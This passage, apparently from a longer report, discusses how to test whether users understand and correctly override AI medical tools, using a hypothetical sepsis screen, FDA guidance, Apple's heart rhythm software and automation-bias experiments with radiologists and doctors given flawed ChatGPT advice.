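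A test with too few people can also fail a good design. If 92% of all users would understand a message, a group of 50 has only a 43% chance of giving the 47 correct answers needed to pass. If the group fell short, the maker would redesign a message that was already good enough, or repeat the test in the hope that it passed.

Showing 20 patients' banners to each of 15 nurses produces 300 responses, but it is not a substitute for testing 300 nurses. If one nurse in ten always reads the banner as "low risk", there is a 21% chance that a sample of 15 includes no such nurse, however many banners each nurse sees. Repeated trials do help to measure lapses of attention, which vary from moment to moment in the same person.

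### Labels on medicines sold without a prescription

The fullest official version of the second view is FDA's guidance *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). A person who buys a painkiller in a supermarket has no doctor or pharmacist to explain the label, so they need to understand it on their own. The guidance explains how a company can show that ordinary people do. It is not binding, although FDA can require a company to run such a study.

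The company first lists the messages that buyers need to understand, which FDA calls communication objectives. Primary objectives are the messages with the greatest clinical consequence for the buyer, such as who should not take the drug or when to stop. Each has a target level of comprehension, set before the study according to the objective's clinical significance. Secondary objectives, such as advice to continue a healthy diet, need no target.

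FDA then applies the stricter of the two readings of 46 out of 50, under which the study succeeds only if the lower limit of the confidence interval is above the target. FDA also uses a wider interval than the one in the table, a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the lower end instead of 5%. The lower limit for 46 out of 50 is then about 81%, and a group of 50 would need 48 correct answers to support a target of 85%.

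The company should also make the study large enough to have an 80% to 90% chance of success if the label is as good as the company believes. If 92% of people really understand a warning and the target is 85%, the usual approximation gives about 180 participants for an 80% chance and about 225 for a 90% chance. Most studies have several primary objectives and must succeed on all of them. With five objectives, each independently 90% likely to pass, the label has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

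Participants should include people who read poorly, in about the same proportion as in the US adult population. The company should measure participants' literacy with a validated test, because years of schooling are not a reliable substitute. It should report poor readers' results separately, because an average can hide a serious failure. If 95% of good readers and 60% of poor readers understand a warning, and one buyer in five is a poor reader, the overall figure is 88%. The same could happen on the ward if experienced staff understood the banner and agency nurses on their first shift did not.

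Much of the guidance is about questions that make a label look better than it is. Suppose the company asks a yes-or-no question about whether a pregnant woman can take the drug. If 70% of participants know the answer and the others guess, the score will be about 85%. FDA therefore wants the company to follow up by asking why. It also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick it as the responsible choice. A question about the sepsis banner that offered "check the patient again" would have the same fault, since no nurse would want to reject it.

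Interviewers record every answer word for word and ask people who answered wrongly why they did so. Sometimes the score and the explanations disagree, for example when a participant gives the right answer for a wrong reason, and FDA wants the company to analyse both. The drug guidance resembles the first view in this respect. It also says that comprehension data do not predict behaviour, which is measured in a separate study of people using the product.

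### Twenty drivers out of twenty

Car makers face a similar problem, but their tests are more dangerous. They need to know whether ordinary drivers can keep the car under control if a driver-assistance system brakes without cause or stops steering in a bend. Engineers call this controllability. Under the RESPONSE 3 Code of Practice, European guidance for developers of these systems, if 20 drivers take a test scenario and all pass, the result supports a claim of 85% controllability.

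If only 85% of drivers could cope, the chance that all 20 drivers in a test would do so is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Because that is below 5%, 20 successes out of 20 support the claim. A result of 19 out of 19 would also have been just enough.

The rule requires only 20 drivers, but good systems often fail it. A system that 95% of drivers can control has only a 36% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one that 99% can control has an 82% chance. With one failure, the result supports a claim that at least 78% of drivers can control the system, down from 86%. A maker who then tests another 20 drivers and reports only the second group has broken the rule, because the 4% figure applies to a single attempt.

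The rule also does not show that a system is safe. A controllability of 85% allows 15 drivers in 100 to lose control whenever the fault occurs. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the system brakes without cause and what happens to those 15 drivers. A simulator test cannot establish either, however many drivers take part.

### Apple's heart rhythm software

Software that lets people record an electrocardiogram (ECG) at home combines both problems, since an algorithm produces the output and no professional interprets it for the user. FDA (2022) placed this kind of software in class II, the middle tier of device risk, and attached special controls, conditions that every product of the type must meet. One control requires usability testing to demonstrate that users can operate the software from its labelling alone, and that they can correctly interpret the output and understand when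 to seek medical care. The rule sets no minimum share of users who must succeed.

The first product of this type was Apple's ECG app for its watch, which looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. FDA's public summary of the decision (DEN180044, transcribed by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics) lists the risk that users will misinterpret the output or rely on it too much, and so change their heart medicine or fail to seek treatment for acute symptoms. The only controls listed for this risk are human factors testing and labelling, so FDA had to rely heavily on the user study.

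The study had three groups: 17 people with atrial fibrillation, 17 people under 65 without it, and 16 people aged 65 or over without it. The critical tasks were those in which a user might misunderstand the result or the app's limits and fail to get care. According to the summary, the success criteria for each task were clearly defined, but it includes neither the criteria nor the number of participants who met them.

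The algorithm's results, by contrast, are reported in detail. Apple set goals of 90% for sensitivity, the share of atrial fibrillation cases that the app detects, and 92% for specificity, the share of normal rhythms that it recognises as normal. In a clinical study of 602 people, sensitivity was 98.3%, with a lower bound of 95.8%, and specificity was 99.6%, with a lower bound of 97.7%. Readers can check that the algorithm passed and by how much, but they can't tell how many of the 50 users understood the screen.

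Even if all 50 participants had interpreted every result correctly, the lower bound would have been only 94% for the three groups together and about 83% or 84% for each group alone. The separate figures matter because people who already have atrial fibrillation are the ones who might stop taking their medicine after a reassuring result.

The clinical study also shows why a protocol should specify in advance which results count in the denominator. The 98.3% figure covers only recordings that the algorithm could classify. About one reading in eight was inconclusive, and when these are included, the share of people with atrial fibrillation who were told they had it falls to 85.2%. A usability score can rise in the same way if the maker excludes participants whose errors it blames on the test room.

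FDA did publish user results for a second Apple product, the irregular rhythm notification feature, which checks the wearer's pulse in the background and notifies them if it finds signs of atrial fibrillation. Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* includes FDA's summary of a study with 37 participants, 16 of them actively interested in their heart rhythm and 21 only casually. They set up the app, waited about an hour and then took part in a half-hour session in a simulated home. Thirty-six of the 37 said that the lack of a notification would not affect their medical decisions. The other reported result covers 35 participants, who all received a notification and indicated that they would not cut back on care if they had acute symptoms.

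The lower bounds for these results are about 88% and 92%. The second would fall to about 84% if the two missing participants had both failed, making the result 35 out of 37. Under FDA's drug guidance, companies should decide in advance how they will treat missing data. They should also avoid asking people what they intend to do, and both of these results are statements of intent.

The same summary shows that Apple missed the goal it had set for how often a single irregular pulse reading would turn out to be atrial fibrillation. The result was 66.6%, with a lower bound of 63.0%. FDA has blacked out the goal itself. It authorised the feature anyway, partly because full notifications, which require five irregular readings out of six, were right 78.9% of the time. So a pass mark does not bind the regulator, but this one did oblige everyone to acknowledge that the study had missed its main target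 and to explain why the product should go ahead.

### The first view's reply

Supporters of the first view answer that their tests are not meant to measure a rate. FDA takes its minimum of 15 participants from a study of how quickly small groups find problems. That study, published by Laura Faulkner in 2003, used data from 60 people with varied computer experience who had used the same software. For each sample size, she drew 100 samples from the data and counted how many of the known problems each sample had found.

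| Users in the sample | Average share of problems found | Share found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Testing 15 users instead of five makes a large difference, especially in an unlucky sample. Going from 15 to 30 adds about two percentage points, and the maker could probably do more good by spending that money on another round of design. This is a sound argument for testing at least 15 users when the aim is to find things to fix.

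Faulkner's study is weaker evidence that few problems remain to be found. The "known" problems are only those that at least one of the 60 people ran into, and a problem that affects 1% of users has only a 45% chance of appearing among 60 people. Faulkner's percentages also count every problem equally, so the 3% that an average group of 15 missed could include the most dangerous ones. The figures come from one piece of software, and other software may have a different mix of obvious and obscure faults.

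FDA is cautious about formulas such as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a related reason. They assume that every participant is equally likely to run into a problem, whereas real users differ in skill, experience and working conditions. These differences average out in a random sample of users, but test participants are rarely a random sample. Suppose one in five nurses can't see a pale banner on a dim night ward, but all of them can see it in daylight. A test in a bright room won't reveal the problem, whether it includes 15 nurses or 299. This objection applies more strongly to the second view than to the first, because the second view relies on a precise figure, which will be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative.

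The first view's other reply, that a maker can meet a pass mark while leaving a fixable error in place, is harder to answer. Testing more people does not solve this problem. If 291 of 300 nurses respond correctly to the banner, the 97% score is well above a 90% pass mark, even if the other nine all took yellow to mean "low risk" and a different colour might have prevented the mistake.

Supporters of the second view can answer this objection by treating the mark as a minimum, so that a maker who meets it must still investigate every dangerous error and remove the causes it can. The arithmetic is harder for supporters of the first view to answer. Removing every cause that 15 nurses reveal improves the screen, but even if a test of 15 nurses then finds no failures, the maker knows only that the remaining failure rate is probably below 18%. That uncertainty is large enough to matter if the risk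 file lists the banner as the control for a fatal hazard.

### Who chooses the mark, and how severity should move it

People have to choose the pass mark, because no statistical method produces it. For safety symbols, a standards committee chooses it, and researchers borrow whichever figure suits their field. For drug labels, the company proposes a target for each message and can ask FDA to comment on the protocol. For most AI products, the company alone chooses the mark. This is a weakness because the company gains from a low mark, and a reader who sees only "passed" won't know how low it was.

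A maker can at least show where its number came from by working backwards from harm. Suppose that, across all the hospitals using the sepsis screen, the banner appears 2,000 times a year beside a patient who really is getting worse, and that one in ten failures to measure again leads to serious harm. A success rate of 85% would mean 300 failures and 30 seriously harmed patients a year. If the hospitals would accept no more than two, the highest tolerable failure rate is

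2 / (2,000 × 0.1) = 1%.

The pass mark is then 99%, and supporting it requires testing 299 nurses with no failures. If the worst result of ignoring the banner were a wasted half hour, a pass mark of 85% might be more than enough.

The inputs to this calculation are guesses, which is why FDA's device reviewers distrust such estimates. Writing them down is still useful, because a doctor or a hospital can dispute an estimate like "one in ten" more easily than a pass mark of 85% given without reasons. Severe errors should also have a stricter limit than minor ones, as with the 5% limit on critical confusions. A nurse who repeats a blood pressure measurement unnecessarily loses a few minutes. A maker could accept that error from one nurse in five and still insist that hardly anyone reads the banner as reassurance.

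For the most serious hazards, cost limits this method. A company can send a comprehension question to several hundred nurses over the internet, but few companies can put 299 nurses through a simulated night shift, and if one nurse fails, the number needed rises to 473. A company that can't afford that test has not shown that the banner controls the risk to the required level, even if the banner did well in a test with 15 nurses.

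## Third view: show users wrong outputs and measure what they decide

A maker could find the cause of every use error and test 299 nurses without showing any of them a wrong output. If 95% of the sepsis screen's flags are right, a random sample of 20 flags has a 36% chance of containing no wrong ones.

Supporters of the third view think a test that shows only correct flags leaves out the main reason for having a nurse there, which is to reject wrong ones. The risk file may include the claim that the nurse will do this, but a nurse who follows every flag out of habit would also pass such a test. Testers therefore deliberately include wrong flags and record what each user decides.

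### Designing the test

The testers need to plant missed cases as well as false flags. A false flag draws the nurse's attention to a patient she can then examine, but a missed case may make her look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Their gaze also rested for less time on what they looked at.

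Planted errors should be as plausible as the model's real ones. Almost every nurse will reject a false flag on a healthy patient with perfect readings, but that is weak evidence of what they would do with a patient whose pulse is high because of pain. One solution is to choose from the model's own mistakes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) did this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with a model that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that half of the advice each participant saw was wrong.

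Some users would make the wrong decision without any AI. Suppose six of 20 nurses treat a patient for sepsis after a false flag, and five of 20 who see no flag do the same. The patient is hard to diagnose, and the flag misled hardly anyone. The test therefore needs a control group that sees the same patients without the model's outputs. It also helps to show half of the aided nurses a given patient with a wrong output and the other half the same patient with a right one. Otherwise the wrong outputs might happen to fall on the harder patients.

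To learn whether the AI changed a particular person's mind, testers ask for an answer before the output appears and a final answer afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which used this kind of sequence. But a nurse who has already written "no sepsis" has thought about the patient and may hold to her answer more firmly than if she had seen the flag first. The review lists "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. The sepsis screen shows its flag at once and doesn't make nurses think first, so a test that asks for a first answer could make the screen look safer than it is. The maker can instead compare nurses who see the flag with a separate group who don't, or use each method for part of the test.

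Before the test, the testers should tell participants that outputs can be wrong, as real users should be told, but not how many or which ones. After the last patient, the testers interview participants about their decisions and ask whether they suspected a trick. The testers should reveal the planted errors only after this interview, because a nurse who has just heard that she accepted a false flag may reconstruct her reasons instead of recalling them. Revealing the errors also protects patients, because a nurse who leaves believing that the false flag was right may apply a wrong idea of sepsis on the ward.

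### Reader studies and the human-AI team

Radiologists have long used a related design, the reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without a device. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists read them first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. Nearly all women in ordinary screening are healthy, so a realistic mix would have required far more images to include as many cancers. The researchers also wanted to see how a high share of cancers affected the readers.

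FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices describes reader studies as the usual main evidence for devices that help doctors interpret medical images. It contrasts them with standalone tests, which compare the model's outputs with the correct answers and involve no user. A reader study compares what FDA calls the human-AI team with the user working alone or with another device. As with drug labels, FDA wants the maker to compare the acceptance criteria with the limits of a confidence interval, not the raw score. The readers should not know the correct diagnoses, and the analysis should account for several observations from the same patient.

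A reader study only partly satisfies the third view, because average performance can rise while users get much worse at handling wrong outputs. Suppose unaided doctors are right about 80% of images. With a device that is right about 90% of them, the doctors might reach 90% accuracy on the images the device gets right and only 10% on those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy would still rise to 82%. FDA recommends reporting results separately for many subgroups, including patients' age and sex, the hospital and sometimes the user's skill, but its list does not include whether the output was right, which supporters of the third view would put first.

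### Measuring reliance

The simplest measures need only the final decisions:

- The over-reliance rate is the number of wrong outputs that users accepted, divided by the number of wrong outputs they saw.
- The under-reliance rate is the number of right outputs that users rejected, divided by the number of right outputs they saw.

The testers should look at what the nurse does for the patient as well as which button she presses. If all she does is dismiss a false flag, she might have dismissed a correct one too.

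These rates include people who would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use the first answer to define two narrower measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the user started wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the user switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the user started right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the user kept the right answer.

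For example, a nurse might at first be wrong about eight patients when the screen is right, and change her mind about six. Her RAIR is 75%. If she is at first right about four patients when the screen is wrong, and sticks to her judgement on three, her RSR is also 75%. Ideally, both would be 100%.

Neither measure includes cases in which the user and the AI agree from the start, because testers can't tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Leaving these cases out makes sense in a study of how people use advice, but a safety test that does so misses the errors the user and the AI share. If the nurse and the model both miss a patient's sepsis, the patient goes untreated and RSR does not change. A maker who reports RSR should also report the over-reliance rate.

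Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Among the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured over-reliance, eight under-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Scoring rules also differ. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even though the resident might have given the same answer unaided. It scored the resident's plan for the patient separately from the rating of the image, and grouped ratings that would lead to the same care so harmless differences did not count as errors.

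### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

A user can catch more wrong outputs by getting better at recognising them or by rejecting more outputs overall, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, distinguishes these two explanations. Here the signal is a wrong output, and the user reports it by rejecting the output.

Let H be the share of wrong outputs that users reject, and F the share of right outputs that they reject. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c, are then

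d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

If d′ is zero, users reject right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A higher d′ means they tell them apart better. A positive c means they lean towards accepting outputs, and a negative c towards rejecting them. Both d′ and the share of cancers found are called sensitivity, but they are different measures.

Suppose the maker of the sepsis screen tests two designs, each with 300 right and 100 wrong outputs. Design B has a larger "Reject" button and a reminder that the model makes mistakes.

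| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected, of 300 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Share of all outputs rejected | 17.5% | 35% |
| Under-reliance rate | 3.3% | 20% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Bias, c | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total wrong decisions | 50 | 80 |

For design A, H is 60% and F is 3.3%, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.83), or about 2.1. For design B, H is 80% and F is 20%, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7.

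The raw override rate doubles from A to B, but 50 of the 70 extra rejections are of right outputs and only 20 are of wrong ones. Nurses have become more willing to reject outputs, which the maker could wrongly present as proof that they have become more critical. Nurses who rejected 35% of outputs at random would have the same override rate as in B and make about 170 wrong decisions. Even an override rate of 25%, which matches the share of wrong outputs, could come from nurses whose 100 rejections were all of right outputs.

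Nurses are more cautious with design B, but they are also worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If they could tell them apart as well as with design A, they could catch 80 wrong outputs while rejecting only about 32 right ones instead of 60. This calculation relies on the theory's usual assumption that evidence about right and wrong outputs follows two normal curves of equal width.

The maker should not discard B because of d′ alone. If accepting a wrong output does w times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 40w + 10 under A and 20w + 60 under B, so B is safer when w is more than 2.5. If the wrong outputs are missed cases of sepsis, w could easily be higher. The fall in d′ is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.1 to 0.9 even if all 400 decisions with each design were independent. The result would justify testing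 a third design that makes wrong outputs easier to recognise, perhaps by showing the age of each reading.

### Writing an acceptance criterion

A criterion such as "users reject at least 75% of wrong outputs" would pass design B even though its users rejected 60 right outputs. A minimum d′ of 2 would pass design A, whose users accepted 40 wrong outputs. A safer criterion limits each kind of error separately and compares aided users with unaided ones.

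For the sepsis screen, each nurse might work through a simulated shift that includes one missed case, one false flag and several right outputs. The screen would pass if the 95% confidence limits supported all of these statements:

- Fewer than 10% of nurses accept the low estimate in the missed case and leave the patient unexamined.
- Fewer than 30% of nurses accept the false flag.
- Nurses reject fewer than 10% of the right flags.
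- At the model's real error rate, nurses with the screen make more right decisions than nurses without it.

The percentages are illustrative. The limit for missed cases is stricter because they do more harm. To support that limit with a one-sided 95% bound, the maker needs to test 29 nurses if none fail, or 46 if one fails.

The fourth statement needs the unaided group and a small calculation. If the model is wrong with probability e, aided accuracy is

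(1 − e) × accuracy on right outputs + e × accuracy on wrong outputs.

The two accuracies come from the test, and e comes from the model's clinical study. The planted errors can therefore be much more common than real ones without distorting the total, as long as nurses treat each output the same way when errors are rare.

### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* says served to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

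| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups' results were almost identical when the suggestions were right, so a test without planted errors would have shown no benefit from experience and no sign of a problem. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

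The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice but has no condition without advice. Some of them might have misjudged the 12 mammograms even without advice. Harder images could explain part of the 60-point gap, but probably not most of it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 of 30 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune to false marks, but the result is consistent with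 the mammography experiment's finding that experience helps.

### Trials of wrong advice from language models

Dratsch and colleagues tested advice that consisted of a single suggested rating. Language models such as ChatGPT explain their diagnoses in fluent prose, and researchers have now planted errors in that kind of advice too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 of the doctors and left all six unaltered for the other 22. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*,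 about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting reasons and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice; after adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Half of the flawed group's cases contained no planted error, so the effect on the other half was probably larger. If the errors did not affect scores on the unaltered cases, the 14-point average difference implies a loss of about 28 points on the altered ones.

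The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the risk. It is less clear how much the errors misled the doctors, because both groups had ChatGPT. A doctor who recognised and ignored a wrong recommendation might still have scored lower than one in the other group, just for lack of a good recommendation. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference in scores came from doctors being misled.

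*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) used the same kind of test to evaluate a remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for both groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The average over all six cases also does not show whether the doctors rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice. A maker would need separate results for wrong and right advice to claim that the traffic light controls over-reliance.

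*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's natural mistakes rather than planted ones. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical literature before it replies. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 64.3% of their wrong first answers when CORA was right (RAIR), and kept 64.6% of their right first answers when CORA was wrong (RSR).

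Those percentages are almost equal, but they are based on very different numbers of decisions. The doctors wrongly stuck to their own answer 61 times out of 171, and wrongly gave it up 17 times out of 48. The paper's counts also imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so doctors who accepted every answer would have scored about five points higher than they did. The doctors' reliance was therefore not appropriate by Schemmer and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone.

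Splitting the results by whether CORA was right shows the harm that the overall average conceals.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |
| All 736 decisions | 71% | 83% |

If those rates held, CORA would improve average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 47% of the time. But average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, and in a hospital a few wrong answers about melanoma could outweigh many right ones about acne.

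The study also suggests which errors to plant. When CORA was wrong and the doctors thought none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23. A maker who plants only unsupported errors would get a reassuring result and miss the more dangerous kind. The study also had the doctors judge the sources, which users in a hurry might not do.

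*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* recorded doctors' answers before and after showing them a model's output. When the output was biased, the doctors' second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio for this effect was about 46, with a 95% interval from 6 to more than 5,000. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but the interval is far too wide to support a pass mark.

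### Objections

Critics object that the method uses artificially high error rates. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, half of the hotel reviews and half of the cases in the trials of flawed ChatGPT advice. Few products that were wrong this often would be used in hospitals. Participants who notice several errors may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work, while ten correct suggestions at the start may make them too trusting. The calculation for the acceptance criterion can adjust the totals to a realistic error rate, but it cannot correct for people behaving differently when errors are rare.

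That correction can still change a decision. If only 5% of the sepsis screen's outputs were wrong and nurses behaved as in the test of design A, they would make about 21 wrong decisions in 400, compared with 20 if they accepted every output. With design B, they would make 80. An override control that halves the errors in a test may therefore not help with a more accurate model, unless the errors that nurses catch are much more harmful than the ones they add.

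The test is also expensive because the maker needs clinicians, realistic patients, an unaided group and experts to establish the right answers. But waiting for natural errors would cost more. At an error rate of 5%, a test needs about 2,000 decisions to include 100 wrong outputs, while planting errors in a quarter of the cases reduces that to 400. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions, and the 95% interval for RSR ran from 51% to 78%.

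*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians. A nurse might use a sepsis flag only as a reminder to visit a patient she was already worried about, without deciding whether to accept it. A maker who wants to know whether the screen is worth buying should study that kind of use as well. But if the maker relies on nurses to reject wrong flags in its risk file, it needs to measure whether they do.

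Nobody has agreed on a pass mark for these tests. Most of the experiments behind the measures offer little help in choosing one, since 20 of the 22 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used lay participants and seven used simulated AI. The unaided group does provide a minimum that the maker can't set for itself, because a screen should fail if nurses make worse decisions with it than without it. That minimum doesn't determine how many extra mistakes on wrong outputs are acceptable in return for better decisions on right ones, and the maker has to defend that choice to the hospitals and patients who bear the risk.

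## Fourth view: safety should not rest on warnings and human override

Supporters of the first three views treat the nurse as part of the safety system and disagree about how to test her. Supporters of the fourth view want the maker to remove the hazard, or block it automatically, before relying on anyone to stay alert. Even an excellent test result for the yellow banner would not satisfy them if the maker had never tried to find out why blood pressure readings go missing.

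### The order of controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks risk controls by preference and effectiveness. FDA repeats the ranking in its main guidance and adds examples:

1. Safe design comes first. Examples are connectors that do not fit the wrong component, and automation of tasks that users often get wrong.
2. Protective measures in the device or its manufacture come second. They include guards, interlocks, warning screens and alerts such as "low battery".
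3. Information for safety comes last. It includes warnings in the manual, and training.

A warning on the screen and the same sentence in a manual therefore fall in different ranks. That makes sense, because the on-screen warning is in front of the nurse when the readings are missing. But the second rank includes controls that work in very different ways, as the sepsis screen shows.

| Control for a missing blood pressure | Rank | What the nurse has to do |
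|---|---|---|
| A cuff that takes a new reading automatically | Safe design | Nothing, if the cuff works |
| No estimate until someone enters a new reading | Protective measure | Take the reading, or assess the patient without an estimate |
| The yellow banner | Protective measure | Notice it, understand it, believe it and act |
| A line in the manual | Information for safety | Remember it, then act |

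Withholding the estimate stops the nurse from relying on a misleading number even if she never reads the message. The banner leaves the number visible and, much like the manual, depends on her to heed it. A maker who lists the banner as a protective measure has ranked it correctly but may still overestimate how much protection it gives.

An ordinary design change can do more than a very good warning. Suppose again that the banner appears 2,000 times a year for patients who are getting worse. If nurses respond correctly 90% of the time, they miss 200 of these patients. If the maker raises that rate to 99%, they miss 20. An automatic cuff that supplied 95% of the missing readings would leave only 100 cases for the banner, and nurses would miss 10 of them at the original 90% rate.

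FDA wants makers to test their controls, wherever they fall in the ranking, to check that they work and do not create new hazards. For example, a cuff that slips down a patient's arm could send the model a wrong reading with no banner to flag it. Unless a design change makes error impossible, FDA also expects the labelling and any training to cover the errors that could still happen.

### Bainbridge's ironies

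In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and similar workplaces, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem with the tasks that automation leaves to people. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

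Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm could monitor the display for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. If the machine processes more information than a person can, or processes it faster, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

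Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without practice and the operator has to step in when conditions are already abnormal. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, but their successors would not have. Similarly, nurses who spent ten years recognising sepsis unaided may supervise a sepsis model well, but a nurse who qualifies after the hospital installs it will have had less practice at the judgement she is supposed to apply when the model is wrong.

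Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues similarly that more capable AI systems are harder to supervise, because accuracy creates trust and people who trust a system more are less likely to notice its failures.

This complicates ISO 14971's order, because automating a task counts as safe design even when the automation needs a supervisor. With the automatic cuff, nurses would see the banner one-twentieth as often and might respond to it less well. If they missed half of the 100 remaining cases, 50 patients would go unexamined. That is five times the earlier estimate and more than the 20 missed with a 99% banner, but still far below the original 200. Bainbridge wanted to keep automation, but recommended regular practice, by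 hand or in a simulator, for the people who would have to take over.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, used doubts about human supervision to argue against policies that depend on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 of these policies, which cover tools such as the scores courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

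He first makes an empirical argument that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, because they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it often does not improve their decisions. He then makes a political argument that officials find it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm when they can say that a human makes the final decision, and that when something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person using it instead of on the agency or the vendor. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

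The second step applies to the sepsis screen if its risk file lists "nurse rejects wrong flags" as a control. The maker then has less reason to fix a model that often misses sepsis in older patients. This criticism is weaker when a regulator examines the model's accuracy separately, as FDA did with Apple's heart software. Many of the government tools that concerned Green had no comparable review.

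Under Green's remedy, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes, and then submit the plan to democratic review. The agency would have the burden of proof, so it could not assume that oversight works if no studies existed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law relies heavily on the kind of oversight that Green distrusts. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Many AI medical devices fall into this category.

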